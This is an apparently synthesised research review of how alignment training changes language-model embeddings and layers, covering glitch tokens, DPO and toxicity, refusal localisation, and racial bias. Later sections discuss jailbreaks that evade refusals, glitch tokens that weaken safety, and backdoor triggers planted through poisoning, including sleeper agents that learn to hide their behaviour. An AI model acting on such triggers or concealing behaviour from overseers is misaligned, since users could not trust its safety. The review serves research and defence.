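OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. The models use the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, so anyone can look up the embedding matrix rows for the spam phrases. About 936 rows of the matrix have lengths of around 2, while the longest exceed 200. The short rows belong to reserved tokens, bytes that never occur in valid text, and one odd byte sequence.

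The obvious explanation is that these tokens never occurred in training and that weight decay shrank their rows. This assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings and did not tie them to the output head. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* supports the second assumption, because it reports that the largest singular value of gpt-oss-120B's output head is 21.76, and no row of a matrix can be longer than its largest singular value. The longest embedding row among the English tokens has a length of 246.7, so it can't come from the output head, provided both measurements used the same model and scale. The assumption about weight decay matters less, because without it the rows would have stayed close to their initial values and would be just as untrained.

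Many of the spam phrases have long rows, unlike the reserved tokens. The row for one lottery phrase has a length of 207.7, compared with 243.7 for "code". If all the rows started at similar lengths, these phrases must have appeared in the training data, because a row in an untied input matrix can lengthen only when its token appears in the input. Adam takes unusually large steps for tokens that appear after a long absence, which could explain why the rows for such rare phrases are so long.

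A model can be trained on a phrase without learning it well. gpt-oss-120B gave the right meaning and language in all four attempts for a token that means roughly "watch explicit videos for free", but in none for the lottery phrase. GPT-5 explained the first token without refusing, though it played down the sexual meaning. Claude 4, the control, was right about all 50 Chinese tokens in this test.

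These results make it very likely that gpt-oss was trained on text containing phrases used on adult sites. They do not show that OpenAI trained it on the sites themselves, because the phrases also occur in spam repositories on GitHub and in lists of terms for moderators to block. Phrases with more search hits on GitHub got more correct answers (rank correlation 0.448), but a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too.

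The English tokens with the longest embedding rows include "accordingly", "code", "logic" and "thereby", which are typical of step-by-step reasoning about programs. Reinforcement learning on code might have lengthened these rows, or weight decay might have shortened the others during a final stage of such training. The weight decay explanation is implausible unless OpenAI used unusual settings, because weight decay barely shortens a row at the learning rates typical of reinforcement learning. Testing whether reinforcement learning lengthened the rows would require a comparison with the base model, which OpenAI has not released.

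In the output head, by contrast, the spam phrases have rows almost as short as those of reserved tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* scores each token by adding up the absolute values of its row's components, so short rows get low scores. In gpt-oss-120B, the average score is 9.95, while reserved tokens score about 0.63 and a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases scores about 0.87. The output row of a rare token may be short because training pushes it slightly away from the current context at almost every step and towards it only when the token occurs. The input row gets only occasional large updates. Row length in one matrix is therefore not a reliable guide to what a model has learned about a token.

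### Repairing glitch tokens without changing their rows

If faulty embedding rows cause the errors, a model should do better when other rows encode the same text. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. It counts a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This definition is much broader than Land and Bartolo's and covers 12% to 20% of each vocabulary.

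Their first attempt deleted the BPE rules that create the glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer would leave the text in smaller pieces. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens rose. Normal tokens broke because the rules depend on one another. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the tokenizer needs the glitch token "rastructure" to build the normal token "Infrastructure".

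GlitchPatch replaces only the glitch token's index, after tokenization, and leaves the tokenizer unchanged. For each glitch token, it searches the whole vocabulary for sequences of normal tokens that decode to the same bytes. It ranks these candidates with a quick estimate, tries up to eight of them in full prompts, and keeps the best one if it passes a separate set of tests. When the glitch token appears in a user's text, the model receives the replacement sequence instead.

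| Repair method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity inside the network | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding row | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small LoRA branch | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | The sequence of token indices | 85.1% |

On average across the ten models, GlitchPatch cut glitch tokens from 14.88% to 2.27% of the vocabulary. It breaks no normal tokens, because it never replaces them. Smaller pieces make spelling and counting easier, which might have inflated the result, but GlitchPatch still repaired an average of 82.2% of the tokens that the models had failed to repeat.

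The rest of the network can therefore handle most of these strings once better-trained rows represent them. The GlitchEdit result also suggests this, since the method repaired more than half of the tokens just by mixing each faulty row with the rows of up to ten normal neighbours. In a tied model, however, the edit also changes the token's output row.

Faulty rows can also weaken safety training. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and another language model judged 23.4% of the answers unsafe. GlitchPatch reduced the share to 6.1% without changing the weights, so most of the unsafe answers depended on which rows represented the request. Post-training had taught the models to refuse harmful requests, but they did not refuse reliably when the requests contained these tokens.

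The repair leaves the faulty row in the matrix, and the model would use that row again if the replacement table were missing. Developers also have to rebuild the table after any further fine-tuning, and rebuilding it takes 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors.

### Word clusters in the output head

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, a preprint by Hisashi Miyashita, has the most direct comparison of base and instruct models for unwanted vocabulary that appears often in training data. He applied singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to break a matrix into simple patterns, to the output heads of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

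SVD first finds the direction along which the output head's rows extend furthest, taken together. It gives each token a score for how far its row extends along that direction, and it gives the direction as a whole a singular value that measures its strength. It then finds the strongest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The output head $U$ is the sum of all these patterns:

$$U = \sum_i s_i\, a_i\, b_i^{\top}$$

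Here $b_i$ is the $i$-th direction, $a_i$ is the list of token scores and $s_i$ is the singular value. If the last hidden vector points along $b_i$, the tokens with the highest scores in $a_i$ become the most likely outputs. Miyashita took the 30 strongest directions and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each. He also measured the average cosine similarity between the rows of those 20 tokens.

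In the four-token example from the discussion of gradients, the output head has the rows (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "cat", (0, −1) for "saw" and (0.5, 1) for "dog". The strongest direction is about (0.26, 0.97), with a singular value of 1.77. The scores are 0.62 for "dog", 0.55 for "cat", 0.15 for "the" and −0.55 for "saw". The top two tokens are therefore "dog" and "cat", which look like a cluster of animals.

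In Gemma-2-2B, the clusters were the same in the base and instruct versions, and the similarity within each cluster changed by less than 0.003 in all 30 directions. Qwen2.5-1.5B changed more after post-training. In several directions, Turkish, Korean and English words replaced lists of brackets and punctuation. In the second direction, the similarity also fell from 0.33 to 0.23. Several other directions contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. He cites their presence in both versions of the model as evidence that such content survives RLHF.

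These findings also apply to the input matrix if the models tie their embeddings, as Qwen2.5-1.5B does. Land and Bartolo list the first generation of Gemma as tied, and Gemma-2-2B very probably has the same design. Gemma would then be a clear case of a model that learned to follow instructions while its input embeddings hardly changed.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Part of the apparent rearrangement in Qwen may come from the method, because the sign of each pattern is arbitrary. In the four-token example, multiplying both the direction and the scores by −1 leaves their product, and so the matrix, unchanged, but it moves "saw" to the top of the list and the animals to the bottom. Miyashita's published code lists only the highest scores. If the sign flipped between the base and instruct versions, the code would show an entirely different set of tokens without any real change in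 the weights. Such a flip could turn a list of brackets into a list of words.

Closely spaced singular values cause a second problem. If two singular values are equal, SVD can return any rotation of their two directions within the plane they share, and if they are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate the directions a lot. Qwen's largest singular value is 135.43, but the next 19 fall only from 22.88 to 14.31, with an average gap of about 0.48. A change to the matrix of about that size, 0.35% of the largest singular value, could therefore be enough to mix neighbouring clusters. Miyashita cites a theorem about small changes to matrices to explain why post-training preserves the clusters, but the theorem guarantees little for directions whose singular values are this close.

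The same reasoning strengthens the result for Gemma. The twelfth and thirteenth singular values of its instruct version are 39.01 and 38.86, only 0.15 apart. Even a slight change to the matrix could have mixed these two directions, but their token lists stayed the same. The matrix must therefore have changed very little, at least in the directions that the paper examined.

Whether the offensive clusters survive is harder to assess, because the paper withholds the words. Readers can't tell whether they are slurs, sexual terms or something milder without repeating the analysis, which anyone can do because both models are public and the code is five lines long. Zhang and colleagues flagged 48 long Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, but labelled only one, meaning "sexual disease", as adult content. Unless the withheld words concern gambling, they are probably shorter Chinese words or come from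 other languages.

Miyashita infers from the strength of these directions that the offensive words were over-represented in the pretraining text, but strength is not a measure of frequency. A strong direction can also come from words that were very rare in training. Gemma's strongest direction consists mainly of English words in an old spelling with the long s, which looks like an f. Miyashita takes this as evidence of a large volume of digitised old books, but Land and Bartolo found that many tokens with this letter are under-trained in the first generation of Gemma, which shares its vocabulary with the second. Under-trained tokens should have very similar output rows, and the similarity within this cluster is 0.89. This explanation doesn't fit Qwen's offensive clusters well, because their similarities are below 0.20.

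The method can also miss unwanted vocabulary. Miyashita found no comparable clusters in gpt-oss-120B, even though its vocabulary contains the 773 polluted Chinese tokens. Thirty lists of 20 tokens cover at most 600 entries, which is 0.3% of that vocabulary and 0.4% of Qwen's. An offensive word could leave or enter these lists after post-training without any change in what the model has learned about it.

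He attributes the changes in Qwen to RLHF, but SFT is at least as likely a cause, because it changed the output head much more than RLVR did in Wu and colleagues' comparison. This uncertainty matters less for the clusters' survival, because if they are still there at the end of training, no stage removed them.

A more reliable test would measure the length and direction of each offensive word's embedding row before and after post-training, and do the same for harmless words of similar frequency. The researcher could publish these numbers without printing any of the words. To find out whether the clusters had changed, the test would compare the space spanned by the leading directions before and after, because that space stays the same when the directions flip sign or rotate within it.

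Even unchanged rows would not show that the model tends to use the words. In the four-token example, "dog" and "cat" lead the strongest direction, but the most likely token after "the cat saw" is "the", because the hidden vector there, (1, 0), points mostly away from that direction. Post-training can make an offensive word very unlikely in the same way, by changing the layers that produce the hidden vector. The model also needs to represent such words to recognise an insult, translate it or help a moderator decide whether to delete it. To measure the tendency to use them, researchers would have to run both versions of the model on the same prompts and compare the probabilities each version gives the words, which Miyashita did not do.

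## What changes inside an aligned model

Researchers compare a model's internal vectors on the same prompts before and after safety training to find out how such small changes to the weights can alter its behaviour so much. Most of these studies find the main differences in the middle and later layers, as one would expect if the embedding matrix stays nearly the same. But a study of racial bias suggests that training can also change how a model represents a word in its early layers, and that this can make its answers worse.

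### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

The first detailed account comes from the GPT-2 experiment by Lee and colleagues. They looked for the parts of GPT2-medium that produce toxic words before the model had any safety training. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream of the last layer, using 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or harmless, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. The probe is a vector that points in the direction that best separates toxic from harmless text.

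They then searched the MLPs for weights that push the stream in that direction. An MLP consists of neurons, each with a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

The neuron's activation $m_i$ is the dot product of the stream $x$ with the key, passed through a fixed function $\sigma$ that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values close to zero. The neuron then multiplies its value vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. GPT2-medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers. Among the value vectors most similar to the probe, Lee and colleagues found several that promote swear words, insults or sexual terms. Their published examples come from layers 12 to 19. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's stream lowered the toxicity score from 0.453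 to 0.305, a drop about 60% as large as the one DPO later achieved, so these vectors help produce toxic text.

The training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuations normally, and wrote the toxic ones while a steering method pushed it towards the probe's direction. DPO stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

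The cosine similarity of more than 0.99 between old and new parameters still allows a vector to move by about 14% of its length. Lee and colleagues also report an average norm difference below $10^{-5}$. That would mean much smaller movements if it measures the distance between the old and new vectors, but not if it only compares their lengths. The one exception was the output head, where the difference was below $10^{-3}$. GPT-2 ties its input embeddings to its output head, so the exception should apply to both, unless the researchers' software stored the two matrices separately.

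The toxic neurons activated less because the residual stream had shifted, and Lee and colleagues traced this shift to the value vectors of many other neurons in the preceding layers. Most of those neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, but GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. So if DPO moves such a neuron's value vector slightly in one direction, the neuron pushes the stream slightly in the opposite direction.

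A small example shows how these pushes add up. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and the stream is (0.3, 1). The dot product is 0.3, which gives an activation of about 0.19. Now suppose 10,000 neurons in the layers below, which is fewer than three layers' worth in GPT2-medium, each have an activation of −0.05, and DPO moves each of their value vectors by 0.001 in the direction (1, 0). Together they shift the stream by 10,000 × (−0.05) × 0.001 = −0.5 in that direction. The dot product falls to −0.2 and the toxic neuron's activation to about −0.08, so the neuron now slightly suppresses the words it used to promote.

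The shift was similar across prompts, and the layers just below a toxic neuron contributed to it most consistently. Small changes in the embedding rows could have contributed too, but Lee and colleagues compared the shift only with changes in the value vectors, so the size of any contribution from the embeddings is unknown. They also reversed the effect of the training, returning the model to about its original toxicity.

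### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, lowering them in the original model should have nearly the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on GPT2-medium and three newer models, using the same training pairs. They selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe and set those neurons' activations to the average level measured after DPO. The model computed all other activations with its original weights.

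The table gives the toxicity scores. Yang and colleagues used a different scoring tool from Lee and colleagues, so the scores for GPT-2 differ from those above.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
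| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from tiny changes in activation across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity, and the others pushed it more. These opposing effects mostly cancelled, leaving a net reduction in toxicity.

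Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether a neuron's value vector points towards toxicity or away from it and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. DPO lowered the activation of the neurons that point towards toxicity and raised the activation of those that point away from it. Lee and colleagues had concentrated on neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations, which make up only 6.9% of the toxicity-reducing neurons in GPT-2. Changing all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. That it sometimes beats DPO is unsurprising, because it leaves out the neurons that DPO pushed the wrong way.

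These results correct Lee and colleagues' explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity, but support their broader conclusion that it does so without removing much. In all four models, the MLP value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their pre-DPO versions. The net change in toxicity was negligible in roughly the first ten layers, though this may be partly because Yang and colleagues took the probe from the last layer. An early layer could write the same information in a different direction, which the probe would miss.

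Their last experiment uses token embeddings directly. They averaged the embeddings of five swear words, subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the result in place of the probe. They then adjusted the activations of 60% of the neurons by about 1%, lowering them for neurons that point towards toxicity and raising them for neurons that point away. Without any training, this lowered the toxicity score to between 0.162 and 0.258 across the four models, close to what DPO achieved. Ten embeddings from a pretrained model were enough to find a direction that controls toxicity throughout the network. In the two larger models, which have separate input and output matrices, the embeddings may have come from the output head, since the paper uses it to find the words nearest to its probes.

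### Where safety training takes effect

Toxicity in these experiments largely depends on which words the model writes. Refusing a harmful request also requires the model to recognise that the request is harmful, which it could in principle do at any layer.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this in a small model with six layers and about three million parameters. They trained it on an artificial language in which each input combines operations (like "design") with the material they apply to (like "cycle" or "bomb"). Some combinations were unsafe, and safety training taught the model to answer these with a fixed token instead of carrying out the operations. For the safety training, they compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which penalises the model for producing unsafe outputs.

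Supervised training, DPO and unlearning each separated the internal vectors of safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters. The gap between the clusters was widest in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning produced a wider gap than supervised training. Jain and colleagues found the same clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

They then examined the weight changes in the MLPs of the last two layers. If training changes a matrix $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, an input vector $a$ produces

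$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a + \Delta W a$$

For safe inputs, $\Delta W a$ was close to zero, so the layer behaved as before. For unsafe inputs, it was larger and pointed mostly in directions that $W$ rarely produces. For example, if $W$ can only produce outputs of the form $(y, 0)$ and the change turns these into $(y, z)$ for unsafe inputs, later layers can treat any non-zero $z$ as a signal to refuse.

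The weight analysis shows how a small change to a few deep matrices can add refusal to a model while leaving its handling of other inputs intact. It doesn't show that earlier layers stayed the same, because Jain and colleagues chose those two layers for their strong clustering. The analysis also explains why some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, succeed. They produced internal vectors much like those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ barely affected them. One type, which mixed safe and unsafe material, succeeded in 97.2% of attempts against the model trained with DPO.

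Several researchers have tried to find the depth at which harmful and harmless requests diverge in larger models. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) compared the vectors at the last position of the prompt. The chat format puts the same token there whatever the user asks, so its embedding is identical for every request and any difference must come from the layers. The paper locates the most important layers in the middle of the network. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared pairs of ordinary requests with pairs that combined an ordinary request and a malicious one. In the lower layers, the two requests in a mixed pair were as similar as two ordinary ones. From the middle layers on, the mixed pairs became much less similar in every aligned model the researchers examined.

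The second paper concludes that the lower layers can't identify malicious content, but its measurements don't show that. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) found that simple classifiers could already distinguish malicious from normal inputs in early layers. The second paper's measurements are compatible with this result. For example, the vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, yet a classifier that uses the sign of the second number can separate them. The early layers may therefore contain the information in a small component of the vector, which the middle layers then amplify.

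A more direct test is to copy weights from one model into another. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) replaced selected attention and MLP matrices in a model without safety training with those of a safety-trained version. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the Qwen pair more extensively, with 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, and 100 harmless prompts to measure unnecessary refusals.

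| Matrices replaced | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| MLP matrices in all 28 layers | 61 | 33 |
| Attention matrices in all layers | 8 | 2 |
| Both kinds, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Both kinds, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Both kinds, first five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Both kinds, middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Both kinds, last five layers | 8 | 0 |
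| MLP matrices in layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

The method replaces only attention and MLP matrices, so the hybrid models apparently kept the embedding matrix of the model without safety training. With those embeddings, replacing the MLP matrices alone restored 61 of the 100 refusals.

Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on MLP weights. But the MLPs in this Qwen design have about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices, so the result doesn't mean that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight. The evidence for their other conclusion, that refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11, is thin. That block came first in all six of their searches for the best combination of blocks, but in the larger test it restored 13 refusals and the next best restored 11. In the Llama pair, no single block restored more than 2 of 30 refusals, and on one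 benchmark every block restored none, so a tie-breaking rule decided which came first. The first five layers did no better or worse than five layers from the middle or the end, which suggests that refusal is spread across the network's layers.

Neither pair of models isolates the effect of RLHF. The Qwen model's safety training used about 15,000 examples of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The safety-trained Llama model started from Meta's instruct version but was compared with the base model, so the comparison also includes all of Meta's post-training.

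### When alignment makes a model overlook race

The studies so far suggest that the early layers play a minor role in alignment. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that post-training can change what a model represents in these layers. The paper tries to explain why models that reject openly racist statements still make racist associations in indirect tests.

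The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in two forms. The words they used included positive and negative traits, terms for guilt and innocence, and weapons and harmless objects. An explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". An implicit prompt gives the model the same words and asks it to pair them up. An unbiased model should pair "black" with the negative words about half the time.

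Post-training reduced Llama 3 70B's share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on the explicit prompts but raised it from 64.1% to 91.4% on the implicit ones. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with first names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time. When they stated that the words referred to colours, the share was 93.6%, almost the same as for the original implicit prompts. This suggested that the post-trained model was processing the two words as colours.

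To check this, Sun and colleagues took the internal vectors for "black" and "white" that the smaller Llama 3 8B produced on the original prompts. They inserted these vectors into a new prompt asking whether a masked word referred to race or colour. If the inserted vector made "color" more likely, the model had presumably represented the word as a colour. They averaged the change in likelihood over all layers, then subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color". A positive score means that the vector favoured "color" over "race", and a negative score means the reverse.

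| Words in the prompt | Post-trained, implicit | Post-trained, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| Names associated with race | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |
| Words marked as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |

The base model kept both colour and race as possible meanings. After post-training, the model favoured colour in the implicit prompts and race when given names. When the researchers had the models describe their own internal vectors in words, the post-trained model mentioned race 74.4% less often than the base model on implicit prompts.

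The embedding rows alone can't explain this pattern. "Black" has the same row in an implicit prompt as in an explicit one, yet the post-trained model scored 0.188 with implicit prompts and 0.005 with explicit ones. Post-training must therefore have changed how the layers process the row in context. A change in the row itself could at most explain why both scores rose above the base model's, and the study did not compare the two models' rows.

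Sun and colleagues propose that a model's safeguards against bias respond to the concept of race, so they don't activate when the model doesn't represent race. To test this, they took the vectors for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the 8B model processed the implicit prompts. The average share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the vectors in layers 5 to 14 reduced the association of "black" with negative words from 100% to 75%, and with weapons from 90% to 70%, but inserting them only after layer 18 had little or no effect.

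They also trained the model with LoRA on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race. Training layers 1 to 20 lowered the share of biased answers to 42.3%, while training layers 21 to 32 lowered it to 58.7%. Training layers 1 to 20 also lowered the share of biased answers to explicit prompts, from 61.1% to 11.5%.

These interventions show that information about race helps when it is present early enough. They don't show which layers post-training removed it from, because a change in an early layer affects every later layer. The LoRA comparison is also uneven, because its "early" range covers nearly two thirds of the network and had more trainable weights than the late range. Its example answers discussed racial disparities, so the model may have learned to give that kind of answer as well as to represent race more clearly.

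Whether the original answers are racist is also debatable. If the model really treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" could reflect the ordinary symbolism of black and white. Its answers to the prompts with names weren't biased against Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is reasonable for a system that talks to the public, but it doesn't mean that the model's racial stereotypes are stronger than before. Either way, post-training made the model less sensitive to a meaning users might have in mind, and its answers became more offensive as a result.

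### Should embeddings be aligned at all?

Sun and colleagues' result raises the question of whether RLHF should change a model's embeddings at all. A model has to represent a harmful request to recognise it, just as it has to represent an insult to recognise one. If training removed whatever distinguishes "bomb" from "cycle" in the embedding matrix, the model could no longer refuse to design a bomb while helping to design a cycle.

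A token's embedding row also cannot distinguish use from misuse, because it is the same in every text. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a request to design a bomb is unsafe, while requests to design a cycle or explain the history of bombs are safe. The decision to refuse has to come from layers that combine the words.

A row could still contain a fixed warning score that the layers add up. Suppose "design" and "bomb" each score 1, "cycle" and "history" score 0, and the model refuses any request that totals more than 1.5. It would handle all three requests correctly. But if "kill" and "child" also score 1 each, it would refuse to explain how to kill a child process on a computer. Giving "process" a score of −1 would fix this but also let through threats that contain the word. Fixed scores can therefore help the model recognize harmful requests, but it still needs context.

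Preference training can also use distinctions that the model learned in pretraining. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B whether to endorse statements typical of a given personality or belief. They trained only the output head, so the input embeddings and all the layers stayed fixed. The model learned fastest where its internal vectors already clearly separated statements that fit the personality or belief from those that did not. On this view, the embeddings should represent language accurately, including offensive language, and later layers should determine how the model uses that information. Yang and colleagues' experiment, which reduced toxicity using the embeddings of swear words, fits this view because the method depends on the model distinguishing toxic words from others.

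A model can reuse whatever it still represents. Lee and colleagues describe the vectors that produce toxic text as "still sitting in the model" after DPO, and their reversal of the training supports this. Yang and colleagues describe harmful abilities as thinly masked. They expect that small disturbances anywhere in the network could expose these abilities, but they did not test this. If safety depends on a refusal signal, it fails whenever a prompt doesn't trigger that signal, as with the jailbreaks in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Lee and colleagues therefore ask whether training could eliminate the regions that produce toxic text instead of avoiding them.

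The two arguments are partly about different content. The embedding row for a slur should encode that the word is an insult, but there is much less need to link the row for an ethnic group's name to that insult. A model may need information that a stereotype exists to generate objections to it, but it could store that information in later layers, where its use can depend on context. Removing such a link from the row would be an improvement if it made the association harder to trigger by accident.

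Cleaning the embedding matrix would probably not remove the association from the model, because it would leave in place the toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues identified in the MLPs of GPT-2's middle and later layers. The experiments on race also show that weakening a concept can disable the safeguards that depend on it. Anyone who cleans the embedding rows would therefore have to test whether the association has become harder to recover and whether the model still recognises abuse that involves the same words. Experiments with deliberately planted behaviour can measure the first.

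## Following unwanted content through the training stages

Researchers can test whether post-training removes what a model learned in pretraining by planting a known behaviour in the pretraining text and checking for it after each later stage. Planted behaviour often survives SFT and DPO, and at least one prejudice that nobody planted appears to have survived RLHF. A behaviour seems most likely to survive when the post-training data contain nothing related to it. But almost all of this evidence comes from the models' answers and word probabilities, which rarely show whether the surviving content is in the embedding matrix, the early layers or a later part of the network.

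### Behaviour planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained language models from scratch at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, they used 0.1% of this text to teach a model one of four unwanted behaviours. Three of the behaviours depended on a trigger, a particular string in the prompt. The researchers then applied SFT and DPO with public helpfulness and safety data, and compared the resulting models with ones pretrained without any planted text.

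| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the planted answer |

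The gibberish behaviour survived even when the planted text made up only 0.001% of the tokens. Without the trigger, the model's answers were as fluent as a clean model's, so a developer who did not know the trigger would probably miss the problem in ordinary tests.

The result for harmful requests is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had no reliable way to measure how well this trigger worked before post-training, so the models may never have learned the behaviour properly. The trigger still had an effect after post-training, often making the answers break down into nonsense. They suggest that their models, which saw only about 5% of the text in a full pretraining run, may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer. Safety training may therefore have removed less of the behaviour than the unchanged safety scores suggest.

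Still, there is a plausible reason why compliance with harmful requests fared worse than the other behaviours. The safety data paired harmful requests with acceptable answers, and the requests came from the same dataset that the researchers had used for the planted examples. Training on this data therefore worked directly against compliance, but it would have done little to counter a preference for one brand of printer, or gibberish after a string that never appeared in the data.

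The study measured only the models' outputs and did not locate the surviving behaviour within the model. The layers must play some part in the gibberish behaviour, because attention has to carry the trigger's effect to the positions where the model writes its answer. The trigger's embedding rows may also contribute, and in an untied model they would survive any post-training that never used their tokens.

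The product preferences are more like associations that an embedding matrix might store, such as a link between a group's name and an insult. A brand's row could contain a small fixed advantage that later layers use in every comparison. The bias could equally be in the middle layers' MLPs, and the results fit both possibilities.

### Behaviour planted during fine-tuning

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning after pretraining to plant hidden behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could persist through SFT, RLHF and adversarial training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and hide the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method relied on a separate stage with large amounts of malicious data, so it may not represent what happens to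 content from pretraining.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result at three model sizes. The researchers used SFT to plant a trigger that bypassed the model's refusals. In their tests, such a trigger could work in over 90% of attempts while barely changing behaviour on normal prompts. They then ran DPO on clean preference data about harmlessness. Afterwards, the reward scores for answers with and without the trigger overlapped, and the researchers concluded that DPO had deactivated the planted behaviour.

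The overlapping scores show that the trigger no longer made the answers noticeably worse, but the weights behind the behaviour may have changed little. DPO, for example, made GPT-2 less toxic while leaving its toxic neurons intact. A stronger test would measure whether the model relearns the behaviour faster than a model that never had it learns it.

The clean DPO data dealt directly with harmful requests, as did the safety data in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But the content of the post-training data can't be the whole explanation, because developers design adversarial training to remove unsafe behaviour, and it did not reliably do so in *Sleeper Agents*. The amount of planted data and the strength of the later training may also matter. The persistence in Hubinger and colleagues' work and the deactivation in the 2026 experiments are findings about behaviour, and neither shows which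 layers were involved.

### A prejudice that nobody planted

An ordinary prejudice may behave differently from a planted trigger because it comes from many different texts. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examined what language models associate with African American English (AAE). The researchers gave a model a text in either AAE (such as "they be feelin too real") or standard American English ("they feel too real") and asked it to describe the writer. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

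The researchers tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the researchers said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

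Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, with GPT-3, which had no such training. When the prompts named African Americans openly, the stereotypes were significantly weaker and more favourable in GPT-3.5. When the prompts used African American dialect without naming the group, stereotype strength was 0.153 in GPT-3 and 0.187 in GPT-3.5, and the favourability of the adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2, was −1.146 and −1.029. Neither difference was significant. GPT-3.5 associated African Americans with words like "brilliant" when the prompts named them, but associated their dialect with words like "lazy".

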